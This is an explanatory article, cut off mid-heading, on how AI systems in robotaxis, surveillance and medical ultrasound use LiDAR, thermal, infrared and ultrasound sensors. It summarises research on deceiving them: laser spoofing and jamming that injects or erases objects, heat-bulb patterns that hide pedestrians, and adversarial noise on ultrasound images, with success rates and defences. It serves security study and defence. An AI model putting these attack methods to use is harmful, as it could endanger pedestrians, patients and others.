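# LiDAR, thermal, infrared and ultrasound sensors in AI systems: how they can be deceived in driving, surveillance and medicine

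## What do LiDAR, thermal, infrared and ultrasound sensors measure, and where does AI rely on them?

LiDAR (short for "light detection and ranging") measures distance with laser pulses. A thermal camera measures the heat radiation that objects give off, and a near-infrared camera measures reflected light just beyond the red end of human vision. Ultrasound devices measure echoes of sound too high-pitched for people to hear. Machine-learning software can use these measurements to brake a robotaxi, alert a guard or outline a possible tumour for a radiologist. For about a decade, security researchers have studied how someone could deceive such systems by interfering with what the sensors receive.

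### Distance from an echo

LiDAR and ultrasound devices are active sensors, meaning that they send out a signal and measure what returns. Most of them work by time of flight, the delay between sending a pulse and receiving its echo. If the speed of the pulse is known, the distance follows:

distance = speed × delay / 2

The division by two is there because the pulse covers the distance twice, once out and once back.

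Light travels at about 300,000,000 metres per second. If a laser pulse returns from a parked van after 400 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), it has travelled 120 metres there and back, so the van is 60 metres away. The clock must be very precise, because an error of one nanosecond changes the measured distance by 15 centimetres. Sound travels through air at room temperature at only about 343 metres per second. If a car's parking sensor detects an echo after 10 milliseconds, the sound has travelled 3.4 metres and the wall behind the car is 1.7 metres away. Cheap electronics can easily measure that delay, which is one reason parking sensors are so common.

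A LiDAR unit measures distance many thousands of times a second in different directions. Each distance and its direction locate one point in space, and a full scan produces a point cloud. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a survey of 48 studies of attacks on self-driving vehicles, defines a point cloud as a set of points with x, y and z coordinates. On a screen, a car appears as dots on the side that faces the sensor, with an empty shadow behind it, and the lettering on a road sign mostly disappears.

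The point cloud adds exact distance, which software would have to infer from a flat picture. LiDAR emits its own light, so it can measure distance by day and night. Waymo (2026), the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, pairs short-range LiDARs with its cameras for situations where centimetres matter, such as driving close to pedestrians or opening car doors. Even without an attack, the point cloud can be distorted near highly reflective signs, a problem Waymo says its engineers have worked on.

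The ultrasonic distance sensors in a car's bumper are far simpler. A small membrane sends a burst of sound and then picks up the echo. The output is little more than one number, the distance to the nearest thing that returned a strong enough echo, usually within a few metres. The sensor works without light and can detect a glass door that a camera may miss. Cars use these sensors for parking and slow manoeuvres, and some small robots and drones use them to keep their distance from walls or the ground.

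Medical ultrasound applies the same formula inside the body. A probe on the skin sends short pulses, and part of the sound reflects wherever tissues with different acoustic properties meet. The scanner assumes that sound travels through soft tissue at about 1,540 metres per second and converts each echo's delay into a depth. Stronger echoes become brighter pixels in a grey-scale slice through the body, called a B-mode (brightness-mode) image. A fluid-filled cyst looks black, while most other tissue looks grainy because echoes from structures too small to show separately interfere with one another. Dietrich and McShannon (2026) point out in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning-Based Thyroid Nodule Segmentation in Ultrasound* that this grain, called speckle, dominates ultrasound images. Speckle may make small alterations hard to spot by eye. A visible-light camera could capture the inside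 of the body only through surgery or a scope.

### Heat, and light that people cannot see

The word "infrared" covers two quite different kinds of camera, and product names often blur them.

A thermal camera is a passive sensor, meaning it only receives radiation and emits none to probe the scene. Every object radiates heat, and at everyday temperatures most of that radiation has wavelengths far longer than those of visible light. *The Heat is On*, which Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues presented at a security conference in February 2026, explains how the camera captures it. The camera uses wavelengths from 8 to 14 micrometres. Ordinary glass blocks these, so the lens is made of a material such as germanium. An array of bolometers behind the lens absorbs the radiation. These tiny elements warm slightly, which changes their electrical properties. Each pixel records a single intensity value,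 and the image shows relative warmth, so a pedestrian stands out against a cold street even in the dark. According to Bhupathiraju and colleagues, carmakers want thermal cameras alongside ordinary ones for night, fog and heavy rain. Thermal images show less detail, however. They do not show the colour of a traffic light, and a person whose clothing is as warm as the wall behind them can be hard to distinguish from it.

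Near-infrared cameras record reflected light, as daylight cameras do. People can see light up to a wavelength of roughly 0.7 micrometres, while the silicon chip in an ordinary camera detects light up to about 1 micrometre. Manufacturers usually put a filter in front of the chip to block infrared and keep colours natural. Many security cameras move that filter aside at night and light the scene with infrared lamps, which people nearby barely notice, if at all. The image looks like a black-and-white photograph, so it can show a face or a number plate that would be only a blur in a thermal image. However, the camera's range is limited to the area the lamps light, and fog reflects the light back much as it does with headlights.

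### From signal to decision

An AI model receives the data a sensor produces from a physical signal, never the signal itself. When a pedestrian steps onto an unlit road in front of a car with a thermal camera, for example, the camera detects the infrared radiation the pedestrian emits, and the model receives the resulting image.

1. **Physical signal.** The pedestrian's skin and clothes radiate heat, and the lens focuses some of it on the bolometers.
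2. **Sensor electronics.** The camera converts the small electrical changes into numbers, typically with 14 or 16 bits per pixel, which allows for about 16,000 or 65,000 levels.
3. **Processing inside the sensor.** Bolometers drift as they warm up and cool down, so the camera corrects each pixel, usually again every two to five minutes. A step called equalisation then spreads out the crowded middle of the temperature range so that objects stand out. The image usually shrinks to 8 bits, or 256 levels.
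4. **AI model.** A neural network looks for objects. For each one it outputs a box, a label such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score.
5. **Fusion.** Another stage combines the thermal data with data from other sensors into one estimate of the scene, either before or after each sensor's own detections exist.
6. **Decision.** Planning software predicts where the pedestrian will go and picks a safe path, and control software works the brakes.

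The numbers in the middle steps come from Bhupathiraju and colleagues, who add that developers generally train thermal detectors on ordinary colour photographs first, then adjust them with thermal images. At 14 bits, step 3 merges an average of 64 input levels into each output level, so it matters a good deal which temperature differences the camera keeps. This processing happens before any AI receives the image.

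Data from other sensors is also processed before a model uses it. A LiDAR unit has to pick out which flash of returning light is the echo. In the thyroid study, Dietrich and McShannon shrank every ultrasound frame from 802 × 1,054 pixels to 256 × 256, about a thirteenth of the original count. Their model then marks each pixel as inside or outside a nodule (a lump in the thyroid gland), a task known as segmentation, and a clinician rather than a braking system acts on the outline.

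Khan and colleagues stress that every module in a self-driving car relies on the output of the one before it, so an early error can affect the steering and brakes. Security researchers call all the points where an adversary can influence a system its attack surface. An attack path is the chain from one of those points, through the processing stages, to a wrong decision. In one attack path, a roadside heat source causes the system to miss a pedestrian, and the car fails to brake. In another, malicious software edits a stored scan before the AI model reads it.

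### Where these sensors are in use in 2026

Robotaxis are the most visible case of AI relying on these sensors. In October 2026, Waymo was operating in 15 US cities (Hong, 2026, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*) and had 4,000 vehicles, with plans for 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). In California alone, it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides that September, according to the state regulator's data (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

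Waymo's newest sensor system has 13 cameras, four LiDARs and six radars, which use radio echoes. Together they cover the surroundings out to 500 metres, according to Waymo (2024). By Electrek's count, the previous system had 29 cameras and five LiDARs, so Waymo removed more than half of the cameras but only one LiDAR. Waymo vice president Srikanth Thirumalai called LiDAR and radar "an additional safety net" (Fortune, 2025). Tesla, by contrast, relies on video cameras alone.

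Far more LiDAR units go into cars that people drive themselves, where they support driver assistance such as automatic braking. For example, the Chinese manufacturer Hesai delivered 729,673 units in the third quarter of 2026, up 65.3% from a year earlier, according to Gasgoo's *Hesai Robot Power Module Shipments Exceed 35,000 Sets* (2026). About 638,100 were for driver assistance and 91,600 for robots, according to 刘 (2026) in *第三季度营收同比增长34.3%，激光雷达出货量同比增长超六成*.

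Thermal cameras are at an earlier stage of adoption in road vehicles. Bhupathiraju and colleagues name Zoox, Nuro, Adastec and Waymo Via (Waymo's former trucking and delivery arm) among the companies that have built them into vehicles, but describe the technology as a "potential solution". Waymo does not mention a thermal camera in its account of its current robotaxi sensors. Adoption is further along in drones. The same researchers list DJI, Skydio and Teledyne as makers of autonomous drones that use thermal cameras to navigate and avoid obstacles in poor visibility.

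Surveillance is the older use of thermal and infrared cameras. Fixed thermal cameras monitor fences, ports and stretches of border. They can detect a person walking at night from far away, and detection software spares guards from watching screens for hours. Near-infrared cameras cover shorter distances at entrances and in car parks, and many home security cameras also use near-infrared at night.

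The best available counts of medical AI devices cover every kind, so they are a poor guide to ultrasound. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, had 1,614 AI-enabled devices on its list in September 2026, up from 1,451 a year earlier, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. Radiology accounted for 76% of the total as of 2025, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*, but radiology also includes X-ray, CT and MRI. One recent ultrasound example is a DeepHealth tool that finds and characterises lesions in breast scans and automates the reporting. The company announced the tool's FDA clearance on 30 July 2026, according to Imaging Technology News' *AI-Powered Breast Ultrasound Receives FDA Clearance* (2026).

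FDA clearance is limited evidence that an AI medical device is reliable. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and publications for every AI device the FDA had cleared by early December 2025. Only three of the 1,357 had a study that looked at outcomes such as deaths, illness or hospital readmissions. Few developers have checked whether their devices help patients under normal conditions, so probably few have checked how they behave under attack.

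### The vocabulary of attacks and scores

Spoofing means sending a sensor a false signal that it processes as real, such as laser light that a LiDAR unit registers as an echo. Researchers call this an injection attack if the system then reports an object that is not there, and a removal attack if it misses an object that is.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often slightly, to make a trained model give a wrong output. The alteration can be digital, such as faint noise in an ultrasound image, or physical, such as hot and cold patches on a person's clothes. In the physical case, the sensor may measure the patches correctly, but the model still gives a wrong output.

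A white-box attacker knows the target's inner workings, including the numerical weights that training produced, while a black-box attacker does not. The black-box label may cover only part of a system, so it means little unless readers know which component it applies to. Dietrich and McShannon's simulated attacker had no access to the thyroid model itself but could submit images and see the resulting outlines up to 500 times per clip. Bhupathiraju and colleagues also call their setting black-box, but their attacker knows from public manuals and data sheets how the thermal camera processes images, and lacks knowledge only of the AI models behind it.

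Researchers often measure damage to an object detector with mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 based on precision and recall. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, meaning that they overlap a real object closely enough. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Suppose a test set contains four pedestrians and the detector produces four boxes. From highest to lowest confidence, the boxes are right, right, wrong and right, and the detector misses the fourth pedestrian. Precision is 1 when the detector finds the first pedestrian, 1 at the second and 3/4 at the third, and the missed pedestrian counts as 0. The average precision for pedestrians is therefore (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4, or about 0.69, though some benchmarks smooth the precision-recall curve a little differently. Mean average precision is the mean of these scores over all object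 classes.

An average like this can hide a dangerous failure, because an attack that barely lowers the score over thousands of images may still make the detector miss the one pedestrian in front of the car. Many studies therefore also report an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attack had its intended effect. What counts as a trial can differ greatly between studies. Fooling a detector in 90% of single video frames is a much weaker result than causing a collision in 90% of test drives, because a car that misses a pedestrian in one frame may detect them a fraction of a second later.

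## Why does a different physical signal give an attacker a different way in?

Someone who wants a camera-based system to misread a stop sign has to change how the sign looks, for example with stickers. Anyone walking past can notice the stickers and peel them off. Laser echoes, heat and sound give an attacker other options for five reasons, some stronger than others. Physics also limits what the attacker can do.

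### Five reasons

An active sensor accepts any return signal that matches what it is built to detect, whoever sent it. If a stranger's laser sends a flash of the right wavelength into a LiDAR unit shortly after the unit fires, the unit reports a surface that is not there. Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues (2026), in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*, explain that the unit cannot distinguish a real echo from other light that arrives during its receiving window. Cryptography can protect the data that a sensor sends onwards, but as *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019) points out, the sensor can still be vulnerable because nothing authenticates the physical signal. Inspecting the point cloud afterwards may not help, because the false points there are statistically indistinguishable from real ones,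 according to *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026). An ordinary camera also accepts light from any source, but stray light in a photograph usually looks like a light, while in a LiDAR scan it appears as a solid surface at a definite distance.

Materials that look ordinary to people can absorb, mirror or emit strongly at other wavelengths. A guard can easily see a person behind a closed window, for example, but a thermal camera records only the glass. Bare metal causes a different problem. The heat radiation that reaches a thermal camera from an opaque surface is roughly

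received = ε × (radiation at the surface's temperature) + (1 − ε) × (radiation from the surroundings)

where ε, the emissivity, lies between 0 and 1. It is about 0.98 for human skin and below 0.1 for polished aluminium. More than nine tenths of the second factor therefore counts when the camera points at shiny aluminium, and a warm panel that reflects a clear night sky can look very cold.

Mirrors can cause errors in LiDAR because the unit computes each point as if the pulse had travelled in a straight line. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) describes how mirrors can create phantom obstacles and make real ones disappear from the scan. It also describes a check that relies on the same differences between wavelengths. A thermal camera aimed at the phantom's apparent position would record only the background temperature.

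Sensors correct and compress the signal before an AI model receives it, and an attacker can manipulate those steps. A hot lamp in view of a thermal camera, for example, can take up so much of the image's brightness range that a pedestrian fades into the background. A car driving at 20 metres per second covers 2 metres during a LiDAR scan that lasts a tenth of a second, so software uses an estimate of the car's motion to correct the positions of the scanned points. In *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, a review of 121 papers, Zhang, Luo and colleagues describe an attack that corrupts this estimate with false satellite-navigation signals, which distorts the point cloud without interfering with the LiDAR itself. They doubt the attack is practical, because the attacker would need the victim's own LiDAR data to plan it.

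Ordinary cameras share this weakness to some extent. *Towards Robust Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Modas, Sanchez-Matilla and colleagues, 2020) describes bursts of light that disrupt a camera's automatic exposure, which typically needs one to six seconds to settle. But a thermal camera depends on regular recalibration, so its processing gives an attacker more to exploit.

People nearby often cannot see the manipulation. The ceramic heat lamp that Bhupathiraju and colleagues used emits invisible radiation, and its warmth is unnoticeable from about a metre away. Infrared laser light and ultrasound are just as hard to notice. An attentive driver may still see that the car is reacting to nothing, but a robotaxi has no driver, and at night even an attentive driver may see very little. Aaryan and Zhou (2026), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?*, a survey of thermal attacks, point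 out that driving systems often give thermal detections more weight exactly when ordinary cameras fail, so there may be no clear camera image to contradict a false thermal one. The equipment can still be conspicuous, though, as with a board covered in light bulbs.

Models for these sensors are often adapted from visible-light models and trained on less data. For example, in *Fooling thermal infrared pedestrian detectors in real world using small bulbs*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2021) adapted a detector for ordinary photographs with just 710 thermal images. COCO, a collection of photographs on which developers commonly train such detectors first, has more than 100,000 labelled images. The adapted detector's average precision was 0.99 on the 710 thermal images and 0.85 on 301 others, which suggests that it had partly memorised its training set.

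It is less clear that this makes the models easier to attack. Bhupathiraju and colleagues compared three detectors and found that one, YOLOv8, lost accuracy more gradually than the others as a heat source became hotter. They suspect this is because its original training included photographs with altered contrast. That is plausible, but the detectors also differ in design, so comparing them cannot confirm it. A better test would train one design on small and large thermal datasets and attack both versions. Companies may also have far more thermal data than academic researchers.

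### What a timing error does to light and to sound

An attacker who sends false echoes has to get the delay right, and the speed of the signal determines how much error is tolerable. Suppose that a false echo arrives 100 nanoseconds late at a LiDAR unit, and another arrives 1 millisecond late at a parking sensor. The time-of-flight formula gives the error in distance:

- **LiDAR:** 300,000,000 m/s × 0.0000001 s / 2 = 15 metres
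- **Ultrasound:** 343 m/s × 0.001 s / 2 = about 0.17 metres, or 17 centimetres

Because sound travels much more slowly than light, an ultrasonic delay 10,000 times as long as a LiDAR delay moves the distance reading only about a ninetieth as far. To keep a false reading within 15 centimetres of the intended place, a LiDAR attacker has to control the timing to within one nanosecond. An ultrasonic attacker can be off by almost 0.9 milliseconds, nearly 900,000 times as long.

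A single LiDAR point in the wrong place also achieves little. To imitate the back of a car, many false points have to line up, each with the right delay and direction, so the attacker has to know the order in which the unit scans the scene. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026), which presents an attack on software that robots use to map their surroundings and locate themselves, assumes that the attacker knows this order. It acknowledges that the attack may work less well on newer units that randomise the timing of their pulses. A timing error of 100 nanoseconds moves a point by 15 metres, so if the attacker cannot predict each pulse more closely than that, the false points scatter over many metres and no longer form the shape of a car.

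An attacker who waits for each LiDAR pulse before sending a fake echo can create points only at their own distance from the sensor or beyond, because the fake echo cannot arrive sooner than a real echo from the attacker's position. Modas and colleagues report this limit for an early attack that relayed LiDAR pulses. To place a phantom between themselves and the car, the attacker must predict the next pulse, which is much harder when the LiDAR randomizes its pulse timing.

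Erasing an object takes far less precision than injecting a false one. The attacker floods the receiver with rapid pulses, which mask the genuine echo whatever their exact timing. This helps explain why *D-SLAMSpoof* recommends randomised pulses as a defence against injected shapes, while *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* warns that existing safeguards do not reliably stop a car from missing pedestrians. Some units send pulses in pairs with a random gap and accept only echoes with the same gap, but in a dense flood some false pulses will match that gap by chance. Nonaka and colleagues therefore also vary the relative strength of the two pulses. In an indoor test with a pedestrian target 40 metres away, this preserved 73% of the measurements under attack, whereas none survived without it. They applied the check to recorded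 data, so the sensor does not yet do it in real time.

An attacker can use the same two approaches on an ultrasound sensor. A false echo must arrive before the first genuine one, while a jamming signal only needs to be loud enough to drown out the genuine echo.

### Which attacks exist at which stage?

The table below sorts attacks by the stage at which they enter the system. *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021) distinguishes two ways of injecting a signal. An in-band attack uses the kind of signal the sensor is meant to measure, such as laser light for LiDAR. An out-of-band attack exploits a hardware flaw to inject a signal through another part, such as a wire that picks up radio waves. Most attacks in the table's "physical signal" column are in-band, and the electromagnetic ones in the next column are out-of-band. A dash marks a combination without a well-known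 example, which may only mean that few people have looked for one.

| Sensor | Physical signal | Electronics and firmware | Processing before the AI model | AI model | Fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiDAR | False or masking laser pulses; mirrors | Electromagnetic interference; malware | False position data that distorts motion correction | False points or objects chosen to fool the detector; poisoned training data | LiDAR error that outweighs the camera |
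| Thermal camera | Heat sources; hot and cold materials | Electromagnetic interference | Heat that skews contrast or calibration | Heat patterns chosen to fool the detector | False thermal detection that dominates in the dark |
| Near-infrared or ordinary camera | Infrared light that people cannot see | Electromagnetic interference | Light bursts that upset automatic exposure | Infrared light on a face that misleads recognition | – |
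| Ultrasonic distance sensor | False echoes; jamming | – | – | Often no image model to attack | – |
| Medical ultrasound | – | – | Altered echo data, where a neural network builds the image | Small changes to the finished image | – |

Unlike the other attacks, malware does not need a false physical signal to corrupt each measurement. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) examines malware inside a LiDAR unit, which an attacker can activate remotely with a modulated signal. Getting the malware into the unit is the difficult part, but once it is there, the attacker no longer has to keep a laser on a moving car.

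The two ultrasound rows describe almost opposite attacks. A parking sensor doesn't produce a detailed image that could hide an adversarial example, so attackers concentrate on the sound itself. In medical ultrasound, an attacker would usually need access to the patient or the probe to create a false physical signal. Altering the stored image is the more obvious method, and Dietrich and McShannon's simulated attacker used it.

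### Physics also limits the attacker

A heat pattern is much harder to make than a printed sticker. Zhu and colleagues first computed a detailed patch with a method other researchers had used for photographs. Added digitally to thermal images, it cut the detector's accuracy by 74.57%. But the patch was fine grey noise, which they had no practical way to reproduce with heat, so they switched to a pattern of blurred warm spots, which small light bulbs can produce. This pattern had almost 1,000 times fewer adjustable values and cut average precision by 64.12% in the digital test.

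When people carried a real board of bulbs in recorded videos, the drop was 34.48%. A blank board of the same size caused a drop of 14.91% just by covering part of the person, so the heat pattern accounts for only about 20 percentage points. In the digital test, doubling the patch's width and height raised the drop to 95.42%, while halving them made the attack much weaker. An attacker therefore has to choose between a more effective board and one that is easier to carry unnoticed.

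Nguyen, Fernando and colleagues (2023) explain in *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* that printed patterns also lose fine detail. A person's body also bends and turns, and several cameras may record it from different angles. Heat adds another difficulty because it spreads and smooths out sharp edges.

An attacker using a laser has to aim it precisely. At 100 metres, an error of one degree moves the centre of the beam about 1.7 metres, and the opening of a LiDAR receiver is typically only a few centimetres across. A wider beam is easier to aim but delivers less light to the receiver. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* lists precise aim, tight timing and continuous interaction as requirements that make spoofing hard to sustain against a moving vehicle.

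The number of points an attacker can inject also matters. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) reported that its equipment could stably inject at most 200, though later equipment has far exceeded that. Geometry is a more lasting obstacle, because a car ten times closer returns about a hundred times as many points. According to Zhang and colleagues, faking an object less than 5 metres from a modern LiDAR remains difficult, and nearby objects are the most likely to cause hard braking. They suggest that a more distant phantom could also make the car brake if it appears to move towards the car's path, because prediction software may forecast a collision.

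The intensity of sound from a small source falls with the square of the distance, so it is a hundred times weaker at 10 metres than at 1 metre. Air also absorbs ultrasound, and at typical parking-sensor frequencies this weakens it by roughly another factor of ten over the same stretch. The genuine echo weakens even more, because it has to travel out and back and most obstacles scatter part of the sound in other directions. A modest transmitter can therefore drown out the echo at close range. Modas and colleagues report attacks on reversing vehicles that worked at up to 10 metres, but only when the vehicles moved slowly.

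### How much of this is new?

Many of these attacks apply familiar methods to another kind of image. If the same method would work on an ordinary photograph, the extra sensor adds another target but no new type of attack.

The bulb board largely fails this test of novelty. Zhu and colleagues had to solve a new manufacturing problem, but they took the calculation behind the pattern from work on printed patches that hide people from ordinary cameras. Dietrich and McShannon's method of adding faint noise to ultrasound images is also a variation on one that researchers have used on photographs for more than a decade.

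False echoes are different because a photograph contains no time of flight to falsify. Attackers can also flood a LiDAR receiver until a pedestrian disappears, jam a parking sensor, or leave a false shape in a thermal camera's calibration. All of these attacks exist only because engineers added the sensor. Ghost images are a borderline case because ordinary lenses also produce them when bright light reflects inside, but Bhupathiraju and colleagues found that thermal lenses preserve the shape of the source, which makes a human-shaped ghost possible.

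Some of the most effective attacks combine a signal specific to the sensor with an attack on the model that interprets it. In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019), Cao and colleagues first reproduced an earlier attack that used laser pulses to create false points in the LiDAR data. *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques for Connected and Autonomous* (2020) reports that the detector's machine learning made it hard to turn those points into a false object. Cao and colleagues then used their knowledge of the model to calculate where the points should go, a familiar kind of white-box adversarial attack. Modas and colleagues report that the revised attack created a false vehicle about 5 metres ahead in 75% of attempts.

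Aaryan and Zhou conclude that defending against attacks on a thermal camera's processing calls for changes to the camera, while defending against hot and cold patterns calls for a detector that can cope with unusual heat shapes. More varied training images might help a detector recognise someone in strangely heated clothing, but they cannot restore a pedestrian whose outline the camera's processing has already erased.

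## How can lasers and electromagnetic interference make LiDAR see false objects or lose real ones?

A LiDAR unit computes each point from the arrival time of a flash of light, so an attacker who controls some of the flashes controls some of the points. Injecting an object requires arranging false points in a recognisable shape, which is harder than removing an object by disrupting its existing shape. Mainly for this reason, newer sensors have made injection much harder, but researchers can still make a pedestrian disappear from the point cloud.

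### Why removal needs less timing than injection

To make a car's LiDAR detect a parked van 20 metres ahead that isn't there, an attacker at the roadside must first pick up some of the unit's pulses to work out where it is in its scan. The attacker must then predict when it will fire towards each part of the imaginary van, and send a laser pulse with the right delay each time. Researchers call this synchronisation. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, class it as a white-box attack on the sensor because the attacker must know the scan pattern beforehand.

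An attacker can hide a pedestrian without knowing how the LiDAR scans, because almost any wrong distance is enough. Rapid laser flashes may move one point on the pedestrian's coat to 8 metres and the next to 31 metres, and make a third disappear by moving it outside the sensor's range. The detector then receives only scattered noise.

Attackers can also hide real objects by synchronising a laser with the LiDAR. Many LiDAR units discard points closer than a minimum distance, because very short-range measurements are unreliable. In 2023, Yulong Cao and colleagues used false echoes to move an object's points into this zone, so the unit discarded them. One of the researchers told Laser Focus World, in *LiDAR sensors have fixable security vulnerability*, that the false signals "go fully unnoticed by the system".

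### From replayed echoes to whole cars

The first published attack, in 2015, recorded a LiDAR unit's pulses and sent them back. According to Sato and colleagues, this relay could inject at least 200 points, but only in the attacker's direction and no closer to the sensor than the attacker. From 2017, synchronised attacks removed both limits, but they produced only about 10 points at first, then about 60 in 2019 and 200 in 2020.

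A car just ahead normally returns about 2,000 points across 15 degrees of the scan, so 60 points imitate it very poorly. For their 2019 attack, Cao and colleagues therefore had to calculate which few points the detector would mistake for a car.

Better equipment has since made that calculation unnecessary on at least one sensor. Sato and colleagues injected more than 6,000 false points across more than 80 degrees, enough to form the shape of a complete car. This undermines several software defences that detect false objects by their sparse or imprecise points.

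Attacks that hide real objects developed similarly. A 2017 attack dazzled the receiver with a continuous beam, but hid only a metal plate about 40 centimetres across, for less than four seconds. By 2023, Cao and colleagues could remove about 4,000 LiDAR points, though they tested moving vehicles only at speeds up to 5 km/h.

### What newer sensors block

Before Sato and colleagues' study, almost all of these experiments had used one LiDAR model, Velodyne's VLP-16. Sato and colleagues examined nine models, three from the first generation and six newer ones, and published detailed attack measurements for seven. They then simulated the measured effects on five detector designs, one of which they trained on five datasets.

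The attacker could draw a chosen shape on only one of the seven sensors, the VLP-16. Even there, the false points were off by about 10 centimetres within a scan, and the whole shape shifted by about 35 centimetres from one scan to the next. The other first-generation sensor fires two lasers at once, and the attacker's beam is too wide to hit only one receiver, so false points appear in pairs at the same distance.

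Four of the newer sensors randomly vary the time between pulses, a feature that manufacturers introduced to stop LiDAR units from interfering with one another. Across the sensors that Sato and colleagues analysed, this randomisation scattered false points with a standard deviation of 1.5 to 110 metres. The average success rate of simulated injection fell from 80–100% to 16–34%, depending on the detector design.

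The training data mattered even more. A version of the PointPillars detector from Apollo, Baidu's open driving software, detected the false car in 88% of cases without randomisation and 10% with it. The same design trained on the nuScenes dataset detected it every time, with or without randomisation. That version could recognise a car from as few as 10 points, which helps it detect half-hidden cars but also makes it easy to deceive.

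The fifth newer sensor uses pulse fingerprinting, which apparently checks for the right gap between paired pulses. About 100 false points still passed this check by chance. That was enough for most detectors to report a car, so fingerprinting reduced the success of injection by only 3% on average. Losing 100 points barely changes the shape of a real car, however, so fingerprinting reduced the success of removal by 63%.

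Sato and colleagues also ran Apollo in a driving simulator, where a vehicle approached a stationary car at 40 km/h. When the removal attack began 18 metres or more from the car, the vehicle crashed in all ten runs with first-generation sensors. It also crashed in all ten runs with a newer sensor that randomises its timing. It never crashed with the fingerprinted sensor, although the detector alone could miss the car in up to 32% of cases. Tracking software, which follows objects from one scan to the next, probably made up for the missed detections.

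One newer sensor lost only 28 points, but this is weak evidence of a good design because the sensor uses an unusual wavelength and the researchers had no laser to match it.

### A pedestrian disappears at 60 km/h

A stationary sensor is an easy target, but in 2025 Sato, Suzuki and colleagues tested object removal on a car moving at up to 60 km/h in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*. A person drove the car, with a LiDAR unit on its roof, along a private road. Attack equipment at the roadside tracked the unit from about 110 metres away. A pedestrian stood beside the lane, 10 metres nearer to the car than the equipment was. The team made four runs at each of six speeds and counted how often the detector missed the pedestrian.

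Against a newer sensor without fingerprinting, the attack succeeded in at least 96% of cases at 60 km/h until the car was 20 metres from the pedestrian. The researchers chose that distance because a car needs about 20 metres to brake from 60 km/h, excluding reaction time. A half-second delay adds another 8 metres, so a car that first detected someone standing in its lane from 20 metres away would hit them.

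The attack was no less successful at higher speeds, so the equipment evidently kept its aim. But the road was straight and flat, and the attackers knew the height of the LiDAR unit.

The team developed another attack for the fingerprinted sensor. It concentrates its flashes on the moments when the sensor scans the target, so it again needs some synchronisation. In the laboratory, this attack removed 96% to 100% of the points in a 20-degree sector on two fingerprinted sensors, while the older attack removed at most 20%. Outdoors, it hid a car 12 metres from a stationary sensor with a 98% success rate over 15 seconds.

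The road results for this sensor look weaker, and they are harder to interpret because the detector missed the pedestrian fairly often even without an attack. The table compares the share of misses in normal driving with the share under attack at 60 km/h.

| Distance from car to pedestrian | No fingerprinting: normal | No fingerprinting: under attack | Fingerprinting: normal | Fingerprinting: under attack |
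|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 24% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 0% | 85% | 50% | 72% |
| 0–10 m | 50% | 85% | 68% | 27% |

The attack on the fingerprinted sensor clearly worked beyond 40 metres. At 20 to 30 metres, the reported 50% success rate is not evidence of an effect, because the detector missed the pedestrian just as often in normal driving. The researchers attribute the lower success rate at this range partly to their equipment, which sometimes failed to pick up the sensor's pulses and so never started the attack. The two sensors also ran different detectors, so the difference in their results cannot be attributed to fingerprinting alone.

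These runs measured detection while a human drove. To test whether a self-driving vehicle would act on the false data, Sato and colleagues mounted a first-generation LiDAR on a small development vehicle controlled by Autoware.ai, an open-source driving system. In this closed-loop test, the software's decisions controlled the vehicle and so changed what the sensor measured next.

The vehicle stopped 7 metres before an inflatable mock car when there was no attack, but drove into the mock car under the removal attack. In a separate test, the researchers injected a false wall, and the vehicle stopped in front of it for as long as the attack lasted. The team limited the speed to 5 km/h in the crash test and 15 km/h in the false-wall test because it had to protect its facilities and had a short road.

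The two sets of tests are fairly consistent, but neither shows driving software crashing a car at 60 km/h. The removal attack also leaves an obvious trace, a random scatter of points. Sato and colleagues suggest that software could detect this scatter and slow the car down, although it still could not identify what was in front of the car.

### Why not use a stronger fingerprint?

A longer pattern of pulses would be harder to match by chance. But safety rules limit how much laser power a person's eye may receive, so a unit that sends more pulses per measurement has to make each one weaker. If it divides the same energy equally among N pulses, each has 1/N of it.

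The light that returns from a surface falls roughly with the square of its distance. The greatest distance at which the sensor can still detect a pulse therefore falls with the square root of the pulse's energy:

new range = old range / √N

Using four pulses instead of one cuts a LiDAR range of 200 metres to 100 metres. Adding pulses to stop rare attacks would therefore make the car worse at detecting distant objects on every journey.

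In their nine-sensor study, Sato and colleagues suggest two ways around this. One is to use a wavelength of about 1.55 micrometres, which the eye tolerates much better. The other is to put more information into fewer pulses, as Nonaka and colleagues do by varying the relative strength of the two pulses in a pair. They acknowledge that stopping an attacker who relays the sensor's own pulses would need an additional defence. A relayed pair would have both the right gap and the right strengths.

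### Recovering the echo, or measuring distance differently

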